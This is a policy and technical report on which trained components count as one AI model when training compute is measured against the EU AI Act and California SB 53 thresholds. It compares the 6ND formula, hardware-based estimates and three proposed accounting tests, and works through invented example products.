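# Which trained components count as one AI model when training compute is reported

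## Training compute, models and systems

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Lawmakers in the European Union and California use it to decide which models bring extra legal duties. Those duties begin above a set amount of compute, called a compute threshold. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Large models take more than 1e25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train.

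Before reporting training compute, a developer has to decide what counts as the model, which may not be obvious when a product has several trained parts. Suppose one developer takes two language models that each took 6e24 FLOP to train, merges them by averaging their learned weights, and spends a further 1e23 FLOP training the result. That developer might report 1.21e25 FLOP for everything, or only the 1e23 FLOP of the last stage. A second developer sells a chatbot that consists of a chat model (9e24 FLOP) and a separate safety filter (2e24 FLOP) that blocks harmful requests and replies. The second developer might report a single figure of 1.1e25 FLOP or a separate figure for each part, depending on whether the chatbot counts as one model or two.

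The numbers here are invented, but both kinds of product are common. *Measuring Training Compute*, an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, counts the first kind as one model and the second as two.

### What happens during training

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. It multiplies by numbers called weights, which make up nearly all of its parameters, and training adjusts these weights. In each training step, the computer runs some examples through the network (the forward pass) and expresses the error in the output as one number, the loss. It then works back from the output to the input (the backward pass) and computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Finally, it shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers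 the loss.

Developers train language models in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pre-trained weights with a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data, such as instructions paired with good answers. Pre-training has usually taken nearly all of the computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, roughly estimates that one kind of fine-tuning on Meta's largest Llama 3 model took 3.5e23 FLOP, about 1% of its pre-training compute. But for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning, it estimates that training after pre-training took about 20% of the total.

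### Two ways to estimate training compute

The standard estimate of training compute uses only the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. It comes from counting the operations in each layer of the network. A layer with an m × n weight matrix W turns an input x into an output Wx. Each of the m × n weights is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the layer performs about 2mn operations per token. The forward pass through the whole network therefore takes about 2N operations per token.

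The backward pass costs twice as much because each layer needs two results. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, the computer has to find the gradient for the layer's own weights and also the gradient for the layer's input, which the layer before it needs in order to compute its own gradients. Each calculation takes roughly as many operations as the forward pass did, which gives 4N. Adding the two passes and multiplying by the number of tokens gives:

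C = (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND

Kaplan and colleagues set out this estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and it remains in general use. Meta's largest Llama 3 model makes a convenient check. It has 405 billion parameters, and in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) Meta's Llama Team gives the length of its pre-training as 15.6 trillion tokens:

C = 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

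This matches the figure Meta reports. The formula leaves out some computation, most importantly the part of the attention mechanism (which relates each token to the others in a text) whose computation grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues dropped that term for models whose width, the count of numbers used to represent a token, is much larger than one-twelfth of the text length. The big Llama model has a width of 16,384. Most of its training used stretches of about 8,000 tokens, one-twelfth of which is under 700, so the condition holds easily. It doesn't hold for stretches of 131,000 tokens, but those made up only about 5% of training. Erben and colleagues allowed for such details and arrived at 4.06e25, a difference of about 6%.

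The choice of which parameters to count in N matters more. In a mixture-of-experts network, a trained gate activates only some of the sub-networks for each input, and the convention is to count only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, does this for Trinity Large, a model that has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. With 17 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.3e24 FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give about 4.1e25 FLOP, some thirty times as much. The smaller figure is better because the sub-networks that are inactive for a token perform no operations on it.

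The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for large language models when a developer has not published a figure. Meta measured 38–43%. In its main configuration, 16,384 chips each sustained about 400 trillion operations per second, or 6.6e18 for the whole cluster. At that rate, 3.8e25 FLOP would take about 67 days of uninterrupted running, which is consistent with the two to four months that Erben and colleagues describe as usual for the largest models.

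They also found that the two methods differed by an average factor of 1.4 across 23 models. That difference is tolerable when the legal thresholds are at least a factor of ten apart. But the average doesn't show how the methods differ for products with several components. A developer can apply 6ND to each component separately, whereas hardware records cover everything the chips did. If two components trained on the same chips at the same time, the records may not show how much of the work went into each.

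### Why regulators count operations

Regulators would like to identify the most capable models, preferably before release, but they cannot test a model's capabilities before it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for counting the operations used in training instead. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, and an outside party such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design. Compute also rises with cost, so the regulatory burden falls mainly on companies that can afford it. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because training with less compute generally produces a weaker model.

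Training compute is useful to report mainly because it tracks capability. The evidence for this comes from scaling laws, which are measured relations between the size of a training run and the resulting model's performance. Meta's team used them to plan its large model. They trained small models with at most 1e22 FLOP each, added results from the older Llama 2 models, and forecast how well a model trained with 3.8e25 FLOP would do on a science-question benchmark. The forecast was only slightly below the actual score.

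The relation between compute and capability is looser outside pre-training. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original training compute. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. A large training run can also produce a narrow model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a speech-transcription model trained with 1e24 FLOP, which the Commission would not regard as general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk. They recommend using it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and would base most decisions about safeguards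 on what that examination finds.

Three thresholds matter for multi-part products. The last column of the table applies 6ND with the dataset fixed at 16.7 trillion tokens, to give an idea of scale.

| Training compute above | Where | Main effect | Active parameters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e23 FLOP | EU | Indicates a general-purpose AI model, if it can generate language, or images or video from text | 1 billion |
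| 1e25 FLOP | EU | Presumption that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | 100 billion |
| 1e26 FLOP | California | The model counts as a frontier model under the state's SB 53 | 1 trillion |

Both invented products pass the threshold in the middle row if their developers add all the training compute together, but neither contains a single training run that passes it alone. The choice of which compute to count, called the compute boundary, therefore changes the legal position of both products, while a 6% error in the formula would not.

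The case for compute as a proxy gives only a little guidance on that choice. Scaling laws describe single networks and relate their performance to pre-training compute. They give no reason to expect that two merged models, each trained with 6e24 FLOP, will perform like one model trained with 1.2e25 FLOP. Adding the filter's compute to the chat model's is even harder to justify on this basis, since a filter may make a chatbot safer without making it better at mathematics or programming.

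### Models and systems

The EU AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, describes models as essential parts of systems that "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. According to the European Commission's help desk for the Act, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user) will typically contain a general-purpose model, and its interface makes the whole a system.

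The distinction is useful, but the terms are unsettled. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy, standards and technical documents for *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* and found no clear, shared definition of either term. They found about half as many definitions of a model as of a system. Company usage also varies. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and a "system card" for GPT-4, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filtering.

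Sun and colleagues propose defining a model as its trained parameters plus its architecture, which specifies how those parameters turn inputs into outputs. A system is one or more models together with an interface and the configuration that connects the parts. Under these definitions, the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, a database that the chatbot searches and the setting that controls how varied its answers are all belong to the system. They have no trained parameters, so they add no training compute of their own.

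The definition doesn't specify how many models are behind the interface. The safety filter in the second product may well be a neural network with its own trained weights, and "one or more models" fits the chatbot whether the filter is a second model or part of the first. Recital 97 doesn't settle this either, because it distinguishes a model from the things around it, not from another model. One possible way to tell models apart is by how the parts were trained.

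### Joint training in a two-part example

Suppose two components, A and B, have one weight each. A multiplies its input by a, and B multiplies A's output by b, so an input x produces the final output y = b × a × x. If a = 2 and b = 3, an input of 1 gives 2 after A and 6 after B. The target output for this input is 10.

In joint training, also called end-to-end training, one loss at the end of the chain updates both weights. Let the loss be half the squared error, ½(y − 10)². Its gradient with respect to y is y − 10 = −4, and the chain rule of calculus carries that back through both components:

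- gradient for b = −4 × (A's output) = −4 × 2 = −8
- gradient for a = −4 × b × (the input) = −4 × 3 × 1 = −12

With a step size of 0.01, b rises to 3.08 and a to 2.12, and the output moves from 6 to about 6.53. Because the gradient for a contains the value of b, A learns to produce whatever B can best use, even if that makes no sense as an answer to any other problem.

Now each component trains on its own loss. A is trained to output 2 when it receives 1. It already does, so its gradient is zero and a stays at 2. B trains on a separate set of examples, one of which pairs an input of 2 with a correct answer of 10. B's gradient is again −8, and b rises to 3.08. When the developer then passes A's output to B, an input of 1 produces 6.16. B still has a large error, but no gradient from that error ever reaches A.

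Total training compute does not show whether two components were trained jointly or separately. If component A has 2 billion parameters and component B has 8 billion, training them jointly on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion, or 6e22 FLOP. Training each alone on a trillion tokens takes 1.2e22 FLOP for A and 4.8e22 for B, which also adds up to 6e22. Developers of real products often combine the two arrangements, using a lot of compute to train the components separately and then training them together for a short final stage. They have to decide whether that stage is enough to justify counting all the earlier computation in one figure.

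## Three tests for what belongs to a model

Three published proposals for counting training compute differ on whether a short stage of joint training justifies one combined figure. The Frontier Model Forum counts all earlier training of components that are later trained together. Erben and colleagues count the computation that shaped the finished model's weights. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) counts nearly all the compute a developer uses on a project, including compute for experiments it later abandons.

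A hypothetical product shows how much the results can differ. A developer builds an assistant that reads text and images. It combines a language model with an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into numbers the language model can use. The developer also trains the language model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The developer then connects the two networks and briefly trains them together. A separate safety filter screens the assistant's replies.

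| Work | FLOP | Joint training | Parameter updates | Project-wide count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the language model | 7e24 | yes | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | 1e24 | unclear | yes | yes |
| Reinforcement learning: updating weights | 2e23 | yes | yes | yes |
| Training the image encoder | 5e23 | yes | yes | yes |
| Training both networks together | 3e23 | yes | yes | yes |
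| Training the safety filter | 4e23 | separate figure | no | exempt if it only reduces risk |
| Generating reusable training texts with a free, open model | 6e23 | no | no | yes |
| Experiments and abandoned versions | 4e24 | no | no | yes |
| Total for the assistant | | 8e24 or 9e24 | 9e24 | 1.36e25 |

Only the project-wide count takes the assistant past 1e25 FLOP.

### Joint training

Under the Forum's brief, a system counts as one model only if it was "trained (at least partially) end-to-end". If a developer combines independently trained models and then trains the result further to integrate them, the result is one model and all the computation counts. If a system uses models that were never trained together, each model has its own figure, which the developer reports only where necessary.

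The brief doesn't argue for this rule directly, but its reasons for two other exclusions suggest the reasoning behind it. It excludes discarded branches, versions of a model that the developer tried and dropped, because information from them is not explicitly part of the final model. It also excludes recomputation, which repeats part of the forward pass to save memory, because the repetition doesn't make the model more capable. Joint training fits this reasoning because what one component has learned shapes the other only when they share a loss, as in the two-weight example above.

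A developer can apply the rule in five steps:

1. List every component that has trained weights. Prompts, databases and settings drop out at this point.
2. For each pair of components, check the training records for a stage in which one loss trained both.
3. Group the components that such stages connect. If A trained with B, and B later trained with C, put all three in one group.
4. For each group, add the compute of the joint stages to the compute of all the earlier training that produced its weights. Leave out recomputation and discarded branches.
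5. Give every component outside a group its own figure.

Grouping chains in step 3 is an interpretation, since the brief describes only the simple case. For the assistant, the steps put the language model and the image encoder in one group with 8e24 FLOP and the filter on its own with 4e23 FLOP. The open model that wrote training texts never trained jointly with the assistant, so its compute isn't counted. The brief doesn't mention the attempts that a model generates during its own reinforcement learning. Counting the compute used to generate them would raise the total to 9e24 FLOP.

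It also sets no minimum amount of joint training. Read literally, "at least partially" would cover a single training step. Meta's largest Llama 3 model processed about 16 million tokens per step, so by the 6ND formula one step took about 3.9e19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of its pre-training compute. One such step would hardly integrate two networks. The brief does describe integration as the purpose of the further training, which might rule out a nominal stage. But an auditor would find that purpose hard to check, and a developer close to a threshold has a reason to claim a different purpose for its last stage.

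A percentage would be easier to check. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose one for fine-tuning under Executive Order 14110, a former US order that required reports on models trained with more than 1e26 operations. They estimate that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant gain, of about 2%, when it uses 14.4% of the original training compute, so they recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15%.

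The 15% figure works poorly for joint training. The assistant's joint stage used 3e23 FLOP, about 4% of the 7.7e24 FLOP already used to train the two networks' weights. A 15% minimum would require almost 1.2e24 FLOP. The brief clearly treats products like the merged language model from the start of this report as one model, but that model would also fail, because its last stage used less than 1% of the earlier compute. Developers could also stop just short of any fixed minimum.

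A better test may be what the joint stage achieved. A developer could test the combined network before and after the stage on tasks that need both components. If the assistant could not answer questions about pictures before joint training but can afterwards, the stage has integrated the two networks, however little compute it took. This would need an agreed set of tasks, and the result would be known only after the stage ended, so a regulator who wants a figure before training begins would have to rely on the developer's plan.

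The brief also counts operations equally at every level of numerical precision and accepts any approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. The assistant's developer could therefore leave out the joint stage, whose own compute is less than 4% of the total, even though that stage makes the two networks one model. If several variants of one foundation model each pass a threshold, the brief would have the developer report only the best of them in each fixed period, such as six months.

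The Frontier Model Forum does not appear to have revised any of this. Its *Publications* page lists sixteen later issue briefs, the newest from July 2026, and none is about measuring training compute.

### Parameter updates

Erben and colleagues start from the operations instead of the components. Their default is to include all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates in the model that the developer finally deploys. They offer two questions for doubtful cases:

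- "Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?"
- Does it create inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

If the answer to either question is yes, the computation counts.

AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that learned by playing against itself, shows why the second question is included. Searching through possible continuations to choose each move took about 5.4e13 FLOP, while training the network on the resulting position took only about 1e11. A count limited to weight updates would leave out more than 99% of this compute. The search results were useful because they reflected that particular network's current abilities, and they would have been much less useful for training another network. The assistant's attempts during reinforcement learning count for the same reason.

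The study does not count reusable material as part of the model. A developer can store a set of machine-written texts and use it to train several models, so the study treats the computation used to generate the texts like the computation used to prepare any other dataset. It acknowledges that this fits poorly with recital 111 of the EU AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that enhance a model's capabilities. The computation involved can be large. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a language model known for relying heavily on such data, took about 25% of the model's pre-training compute budget.

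The test has a more basic problem with products that have several components, because both questions refer to "the model" and the developer must know which components that includes before answering them. Training the safety filter updates the final model's parameters if "the final model" means everything behind the chat window, but not if it means only the two joined networks. To address this, the study adds separate recommendations for merged models, networks with pretrained parts and ensembles, not all of which follow from the two questions.

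The study also limits how much work the developer has to do. Operations that together use less than 20% of total training compute need no detailed tracking, although the authorities can still require a developer to count a particular technique if they are worried about its risks. The 20% comes from measurement error. The study asks developers to report both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate and take the geometric mean. With the average gap of 1.4 between the two, that gives:

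√(1 × 1.4) ≈ 1.18

The mean is about 18% above the lower estimate, which the study rounds up to 20%. Its annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, but that gives 17%, so the inconsistency hardly matters. Erben and colleagues argue that anything below 20% falls within the uncertainty of the estimate.

Leaving operations out can only lower a reported figure, whereas measurement error can raise or lower it. If untracked operations are left out of the total, as the study seems to intend, a developer that had used almost 1.25e25 FLOP could report less than 1e25. The developer would still have to estimate the small operations to know that they stay below 20%.

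A small share of compute can also make a large difference to what a model can do. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose score on a competition-mathematics test rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning. That stage used about one-fifth as much compute as pre-training, or about 17% of the two combined. It would fall under the 20% rule unless a regulator already knew enough to ask about it. The power to ask is therefore an important part of the proposal, but regulators would need another source of information to use it well.

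### The project-wide count

Casper and colleagues object to drawing the line around the final network at all. They would count all the technical compute that a developer spends on developing a model. By development they mean curating data, training models, building the software around a model and testing the result. They include work that never contributed directly to the finished weights, such as evaluations and unsuccessful versions. (They make the same argument for money and want a separate threshold for cost, because a developer can swap computation for paid human work when it needs training data.)

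Their main concern is that developers could game the Forum's guidelines, which count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches and recomputation. They argue that this would let developers omit substantial parts of the development process. Once a category is exempt, developers have an incentive to move work into it. They also point out that the Forum represents the interests of the large technology companies behind it.

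The charge is persuasive against excluding discarded branches, but weaker against excluding recomputation. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the best. The weights of the other nine are not in the product, but without those nine runs the developer would have had nothing to choose from. Recomputing the entire forward pass adds about 2ND operations to the usual 6ND, an increase of one-third, but produces the same model as storing the results would.

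A developer could get around the joint-training rule by skipping the joint stage and reporting two smaller figures. How serious this loophole is depends on how the components communicate. An assistant that combines a language model with an image encoder would perform much worse without joint training, because the language model can make little use of the encoder's output until some training has taught the two to work together. Components that exchange ordinary text can work together without a joint stage, so skipping it would reduce performance much less. Casper and colleagues don't give an example of a developer that avoided joint training to lower its figure. Their main example of a misleadingly low count is one that omits a separate teacher model.

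They make two exceptions of their own. The first covers models and datasets that others have released openly and the developer obtains for free. Their origins are often too poorly documented for their compute to be counted, and anyone can start from them. To prevent a developer from releasing a half-finished model and then treating it as free, regulators could still count anything it had released recently, for example in the six months before development began. Companies in a formal partnership would count as one developer.

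Under this exception, the same assistant can have different compute totals depending on who pre-trained its language model. If the assistant's developer had downloaded an identical language model instead of pre-training its own, the project-wide total would have been 6.6e24 FLOP instead of 1.36e25. Casper and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, in which a developer improves an open model that has already passed a threshold, but they leave the solution to regulators.

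The other exception is for work that a developer does only to reduce risks to society, such as removing child sexual abuse material from training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests. Counting this work could discourage developers from doing it. To exempt it, a developer would have to justify each exemption in an auditable report and show that the work did not also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because safety techniques can also improve capabilities and the two are often hard to tell apart. Casper and colleagues accept that there is no clear line between them, but expect the reports to limit how the exemption is used.

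They also concede that some disagreement over what belongs to a project is unavoidable, because companies do basic research that helps several models. A developer that pays to use another company's closed model will not know how much computation each answer took and will have to estimate it, and these estimates can be wrong or self-serving. They propose an itemised report, similar to a company's financial accounts, in which the developer explains its estimates and exemptions. They expect that turning the principles into a workable standard may require compromises.

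### How much larger a wider count can be

There is little public data on what companies spend on a single project, but there is some on their total research and development (R&D) spending. In an analysis for Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' R&D compute spending went to the final training runs of released models. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI companies, draw on documents from their stock market listings.

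| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Total spending relative to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 times |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to autumn 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 times |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 times |

A developer can't use the last column to convert a narrow count into a project-wide one. R&D spending is broader than the count that Casper and colleagues propose, since it includes basic research and unreleased models. The figures are also in dollars, and the gap in FLOP should be smaller, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run, so a dollar spent on them probably buys fewer operations. The estimates are uncertain too. About 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute went to one video model, which Denain and Wu estimate at anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.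 Even so, the two counts could differ several-fold, which is much more than the two methods of estimating training compute disagree.

In a rare comparison, IBM's transparency report estimates that the final training run of Granite 3.0 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, took 5.66e23 FLOP. Developing the whole Granite 3.0 family took 5.30e24 FLOP, more than nine times as much. Part of that difference comes from the other models in the family. IBM gives a figure for the family because most of its experiments with data mixtures and training settings helped all the models. A project-wide count for one model would need a rule for dividing the compute used in those experiments among the models, and Casper and colleagues do not offer one.

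*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores AI companies on how much they disclose and has separate indicators for final-run compute and compute including R&D. IBM disclosed both numbers. The form that companies fill in has a sample answer for each indicator, and both samples cite the Forum's brief as the method of measurement. That method can't be right for the R&D figure, because the brief leaves out the experiments that the indicator covers.

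### Choosing between the tests

The joint-training rule is the easiest to apply, because a developer mainly needs to know which components trained together. The parameter-update test needs a more detailed breakdown. Erben and colleagues prefer hardware records for regulation, but a developer could isolate the operations that count only by running them on separate machines. A project-wide total may be simpler to calculate than it appears. IBM multiplied the number of chip-hours by an average speed. The hard part is deciding which chip-hours belong to which model.

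Hardware estimates can be uncertain even when everyone agrees on what to count. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's account of training a family of language models, gives about 4.6e23 FLOP for the larger model. Assuming the usual 30% utilisation would have given less than half that figure. Two training stages accounted for 85% of the compute, and the developer estimated that they ran at 85% and 56% of peak speed. For a product near a threshold, the assumed utilisation could matter as much as the choice of test.

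None of the tests tracks capability closely. The parameter-update test probably comes closest, since it includes everything that shaped the weights in use, but it counts every operation equally. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, an OpenAI model that was probably built on it with additional reasoning training. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1-high scored 77%, partly because o1-high was allowed to think for longer. Epoch AI guesses that the extra training used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed very little. Epoch AI's own database of models uses a narrower count than the parameter-update test, adding pre-training to post-training but leaving out supporting work such as generating synthetic data.

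The project-wide count has the weakest link to the model itself. A company that makes many mistakes will report more compute than a competitor that reaches the same result on the first try. As Denain and Wu point out, companies behind the frontier can also learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip much of the experimentation. Two equally capable models could then have very different totals, with the higher total for the one built first. A regulator might still want that number to find the companies that are advancing the frontier, but it is less informative about either model.

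The project-wide count's main advantage is that it is hard to game, although its exemptions and estimates give developers new ways to hide computation. It also has a practical benefit that Casper and colleagues don't mention, which is that a regulator could compare the total with a cloud provider's bill. With narrower counts, someone would have to check how the developer divided up that bill. Such checks are still mostly hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the compute rules it compared all depend on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to verify them.

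The three proposals partly answer different questions. Only the joint-training rule directly defines which components form one model, and it is the best starting point for a product with several of them, even though it sets no minimum. The parameter-update test is more useful afterwards, for deciding which operations count within that model. The project-wide count measures a developer's effort and would work better as an additional figure than as a replacement for the other two.

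Some proposals avoid the compute boundary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would define frontier AI by performance, including any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. A developer could then test the assistant and its filter as one product without deciding how many models it contains, but only after building it. Epoch AI suggests that policymakers consider regulating organisations or particular applications instead of individual models, which would make the exact definition of training compute less important. *Beyond Training* (2026) keeps compute thresholds as an early filter but focuses mainly on what they leave out. It describes Erben and colleagues' framework as the most technically detailed defence of thresholds, but notes that the framework covers only training. A model can also perform better when it uses more computation to answer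 each question, and a count of training compute does not capture that improvement, wherever the developer draws the boundary.

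## What European and American rules count

No developer has to follow the three tests in the previous section. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are binding law, but neither has a clear rule for a model made from several trained parts. The European Commission has published much more detailed instructions, but they are not binding.

### Article 51 and recital 111

Article 51 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the class with the heaviest duties. A model belongs to this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is greater than 1e25 FLOP.

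The article doesn't explain what "cumulative" covers, but Recital 111 partly does. It includes computation used for activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but not merging. A recital helps courts interpret an article but creates no duties of its own.

When a model passes 1e25 FLOP, its provider (the Act's term for the company that puts a model on the market) has to notify the Commission. The provider can argue at the same time that the model does not belong in the class of most advanced models, and the burden of proof is on the provider. Benchmark results can support its case, but the Commission won't accept safety measures as a reason to leave a model out of the class.

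Article 51(3) also allows the Commission to change the threshold through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, records that lawmakers amended the Act in 2026. A provider close to the threshold should therefore check the current text of Article 51, including any changes made by that year's Digital Omnibus, before relying on the figure.

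### How much weight the guidelines carry

The detailed counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). In May 2026, the Commission's page for the guidelines still offered only the version of 18 July 2025. The Commission can revise or withdraw them as the technology changes.

The European Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, as the Commission confirms in its answers to common questions about the guidelines. The Commission will nevertheless base its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and it can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block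 market access*). A provider may count differently, but it would have to defend its method to the Commission, which wrote the guidelines.

### Two meanings of training compute

The European Commission uses "training compute" in two senses. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For a model with systemic risk, and when deciding whether a model counts as one, it means the wider cumulative amount of compute.

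Suppose a developer spends 9e22 FLOP updating a small language model's weights and another 3e22 FLOP generating private training texts. The narrow figure, which counts only the weight updates, is 9e22, just below the 1e23 threshold that indicates a general-purpose model. The cumulative figure, which counts both, is 1.2e23, but it applies only to the 1e25 threshold and is far below it.

The narrow meaning resembles the default that Erben and colleagues propose, but the guidelines omit their second question, about inputs that depend on the model's current state. It is therefore unclear whether the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning contribute "directly" to its updates. This matters less for the cumulative count, which includes the attempts under the general rule because they help improve the model.

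### What goes into the cumulative count

Under that general rule, providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes all compute used to update the parameters directly, to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, and to train any existing weights that the provider merges, averages or uses as a starting point.

The European Commission lists several kinds of compute that a provider may leave out:

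- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and other tests that only diagnose the model
- experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them
- training a parent model for distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's outputs
- training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning
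- recomputation to save memory

The guidelines count reused weights more broadly than the Frontier Model Forum's rule does, because they don't require joint training. A provider that averages the weights of two models and does no more training must still add the compute used to train both. The guidelines also make no exception for weights that another company trained or released for free, although Casper and colleagues would exempt most openly released models. Reused weights count only if the provider has put them into the model it is counting. The guidelines' annex on training compute has no rule for adding up separate models that merely share an interface.

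The exclusion for experiments is harder to apply. If a provider generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. If it tries out a method of generating data and discards everything, it can leave out the whole experiment. The guidelines don't specify whether a provider that trains ten versions of a model and releases the best has to count the other nine runs, which could change the total severalfold. By the reasoning about samples, those runs should count because the selection depended on them. But the provider could argue that the exclusion covers them because they contributed "only through lessons learnt by humans".

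The assistant from the previous section shows how the general rule works. Its developer would count the language model's pre-training, both parts of its reinforcement learning, the image encoder, the joint stage and the machine-written training texts, assuming that it keeps those texts private:

7e24 + 1e24 + 2e23 + 5e23 + 3e23 + 6e23 = 9.6e24 FLOP

The abandoned experiments, which used 4e24 FLOP, don't count toward the total if people only learned from them. The safety filter doesn't count either, because the annex doesn't mention filters and the developer never combined the filter's weights with the assistant's. If the developer published the training texts, its total would fall to 9e24 FLOP, even though the assistant would be the same.

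### A margin of 30%

A provider can use any estimation method if it believes the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For the assistant, the true value could therefore be anywhere from 6.7e24 to about 1.25e25 FLOP. The estimate is below the threshold, but the upper part of the range is above it.

The European Commission doesn't explain what a provider should do when the error range of its compute estimate includes the threshold. It expects a provider whose estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring its actual and planned compute. If the provider learns that the model has passed the threshold or will pass it, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. The Commission's margin of error is much wider than the 20% that Erben and colleagues suggest, which it justifies by the difficulty of making precise estimates, especially before training ends. That difficulty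 doesn't justify leaving out work that the provider knows it should count. Providers also have to document their assumptions, which should make a deliberate omission easier to spot.

The guidelines offer the 6ND formula as one method only for some dense language models, in which every parameter is active for every token. They define N as the total number of parameters, so the formula doesn't suit mixture-of-experts networks. For those, a provider can use the guidelines' more general formula, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass.

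### Why later training belongs to the same model

The European Commission acknowledges that it is now hard to say where one model ends and the next begins, because a provider may distil a model, merge its weights with others or quantise it (store its weights with fewer digits). It therefore defines "model" broadly. Under this definition, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the same provider later develops from that run, before or after release, is part of the same model.

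Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 8e24 FLOP and releases it. A year later, it spends 3e24 FLOP on reinforcement learning and releases the improved version. Under the guidelines, both releases count as one model with a cumulative total of 1.1e25 FLOP, so the provider has to notify the Commission. If the releases were counted separately, neither would pass 1e25.

This is slightly hard to reconcile with recital 111, which refers to activities "prior to deployment". The two may be consistent because the second stage, though it came after the first release, took place before the improved version was deployed. The guidelines support this reading, since they say providers should track cumulative compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

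Under the broad definition, a provider must keep one set of technical documents up to date for the model and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk for as long as the model is in use. It doesn't have to start either task again with every update.

This approach works best when a model has one large pre-training run. A provider that merges two models pre-trained from scratch has two such runs, and the guidelines don't specify whether the result continues one lifecycle, continues both or begins a third. The provider can still use the rule on reused weights to determine which compute to add, so the uncertainty affects the documents more than the compute total.

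### When another company modifies a model

Different rules apply when the later training is done by another company that isn't acting on the original provider's behalf. The European Commission treats that company as a new provider, with a provider's duties, only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than one-third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

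The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of new data costs more compute on a larger model. The 6ND formula shows why this treats large and small models alike. If a company retrains all N parameters of a model on D₂ new tokens, and the original training used D₁ tokens, the criterion becomes:

6ND₂ > ⅓ × 6ND₁, or D₂ > ⅓ × D₁

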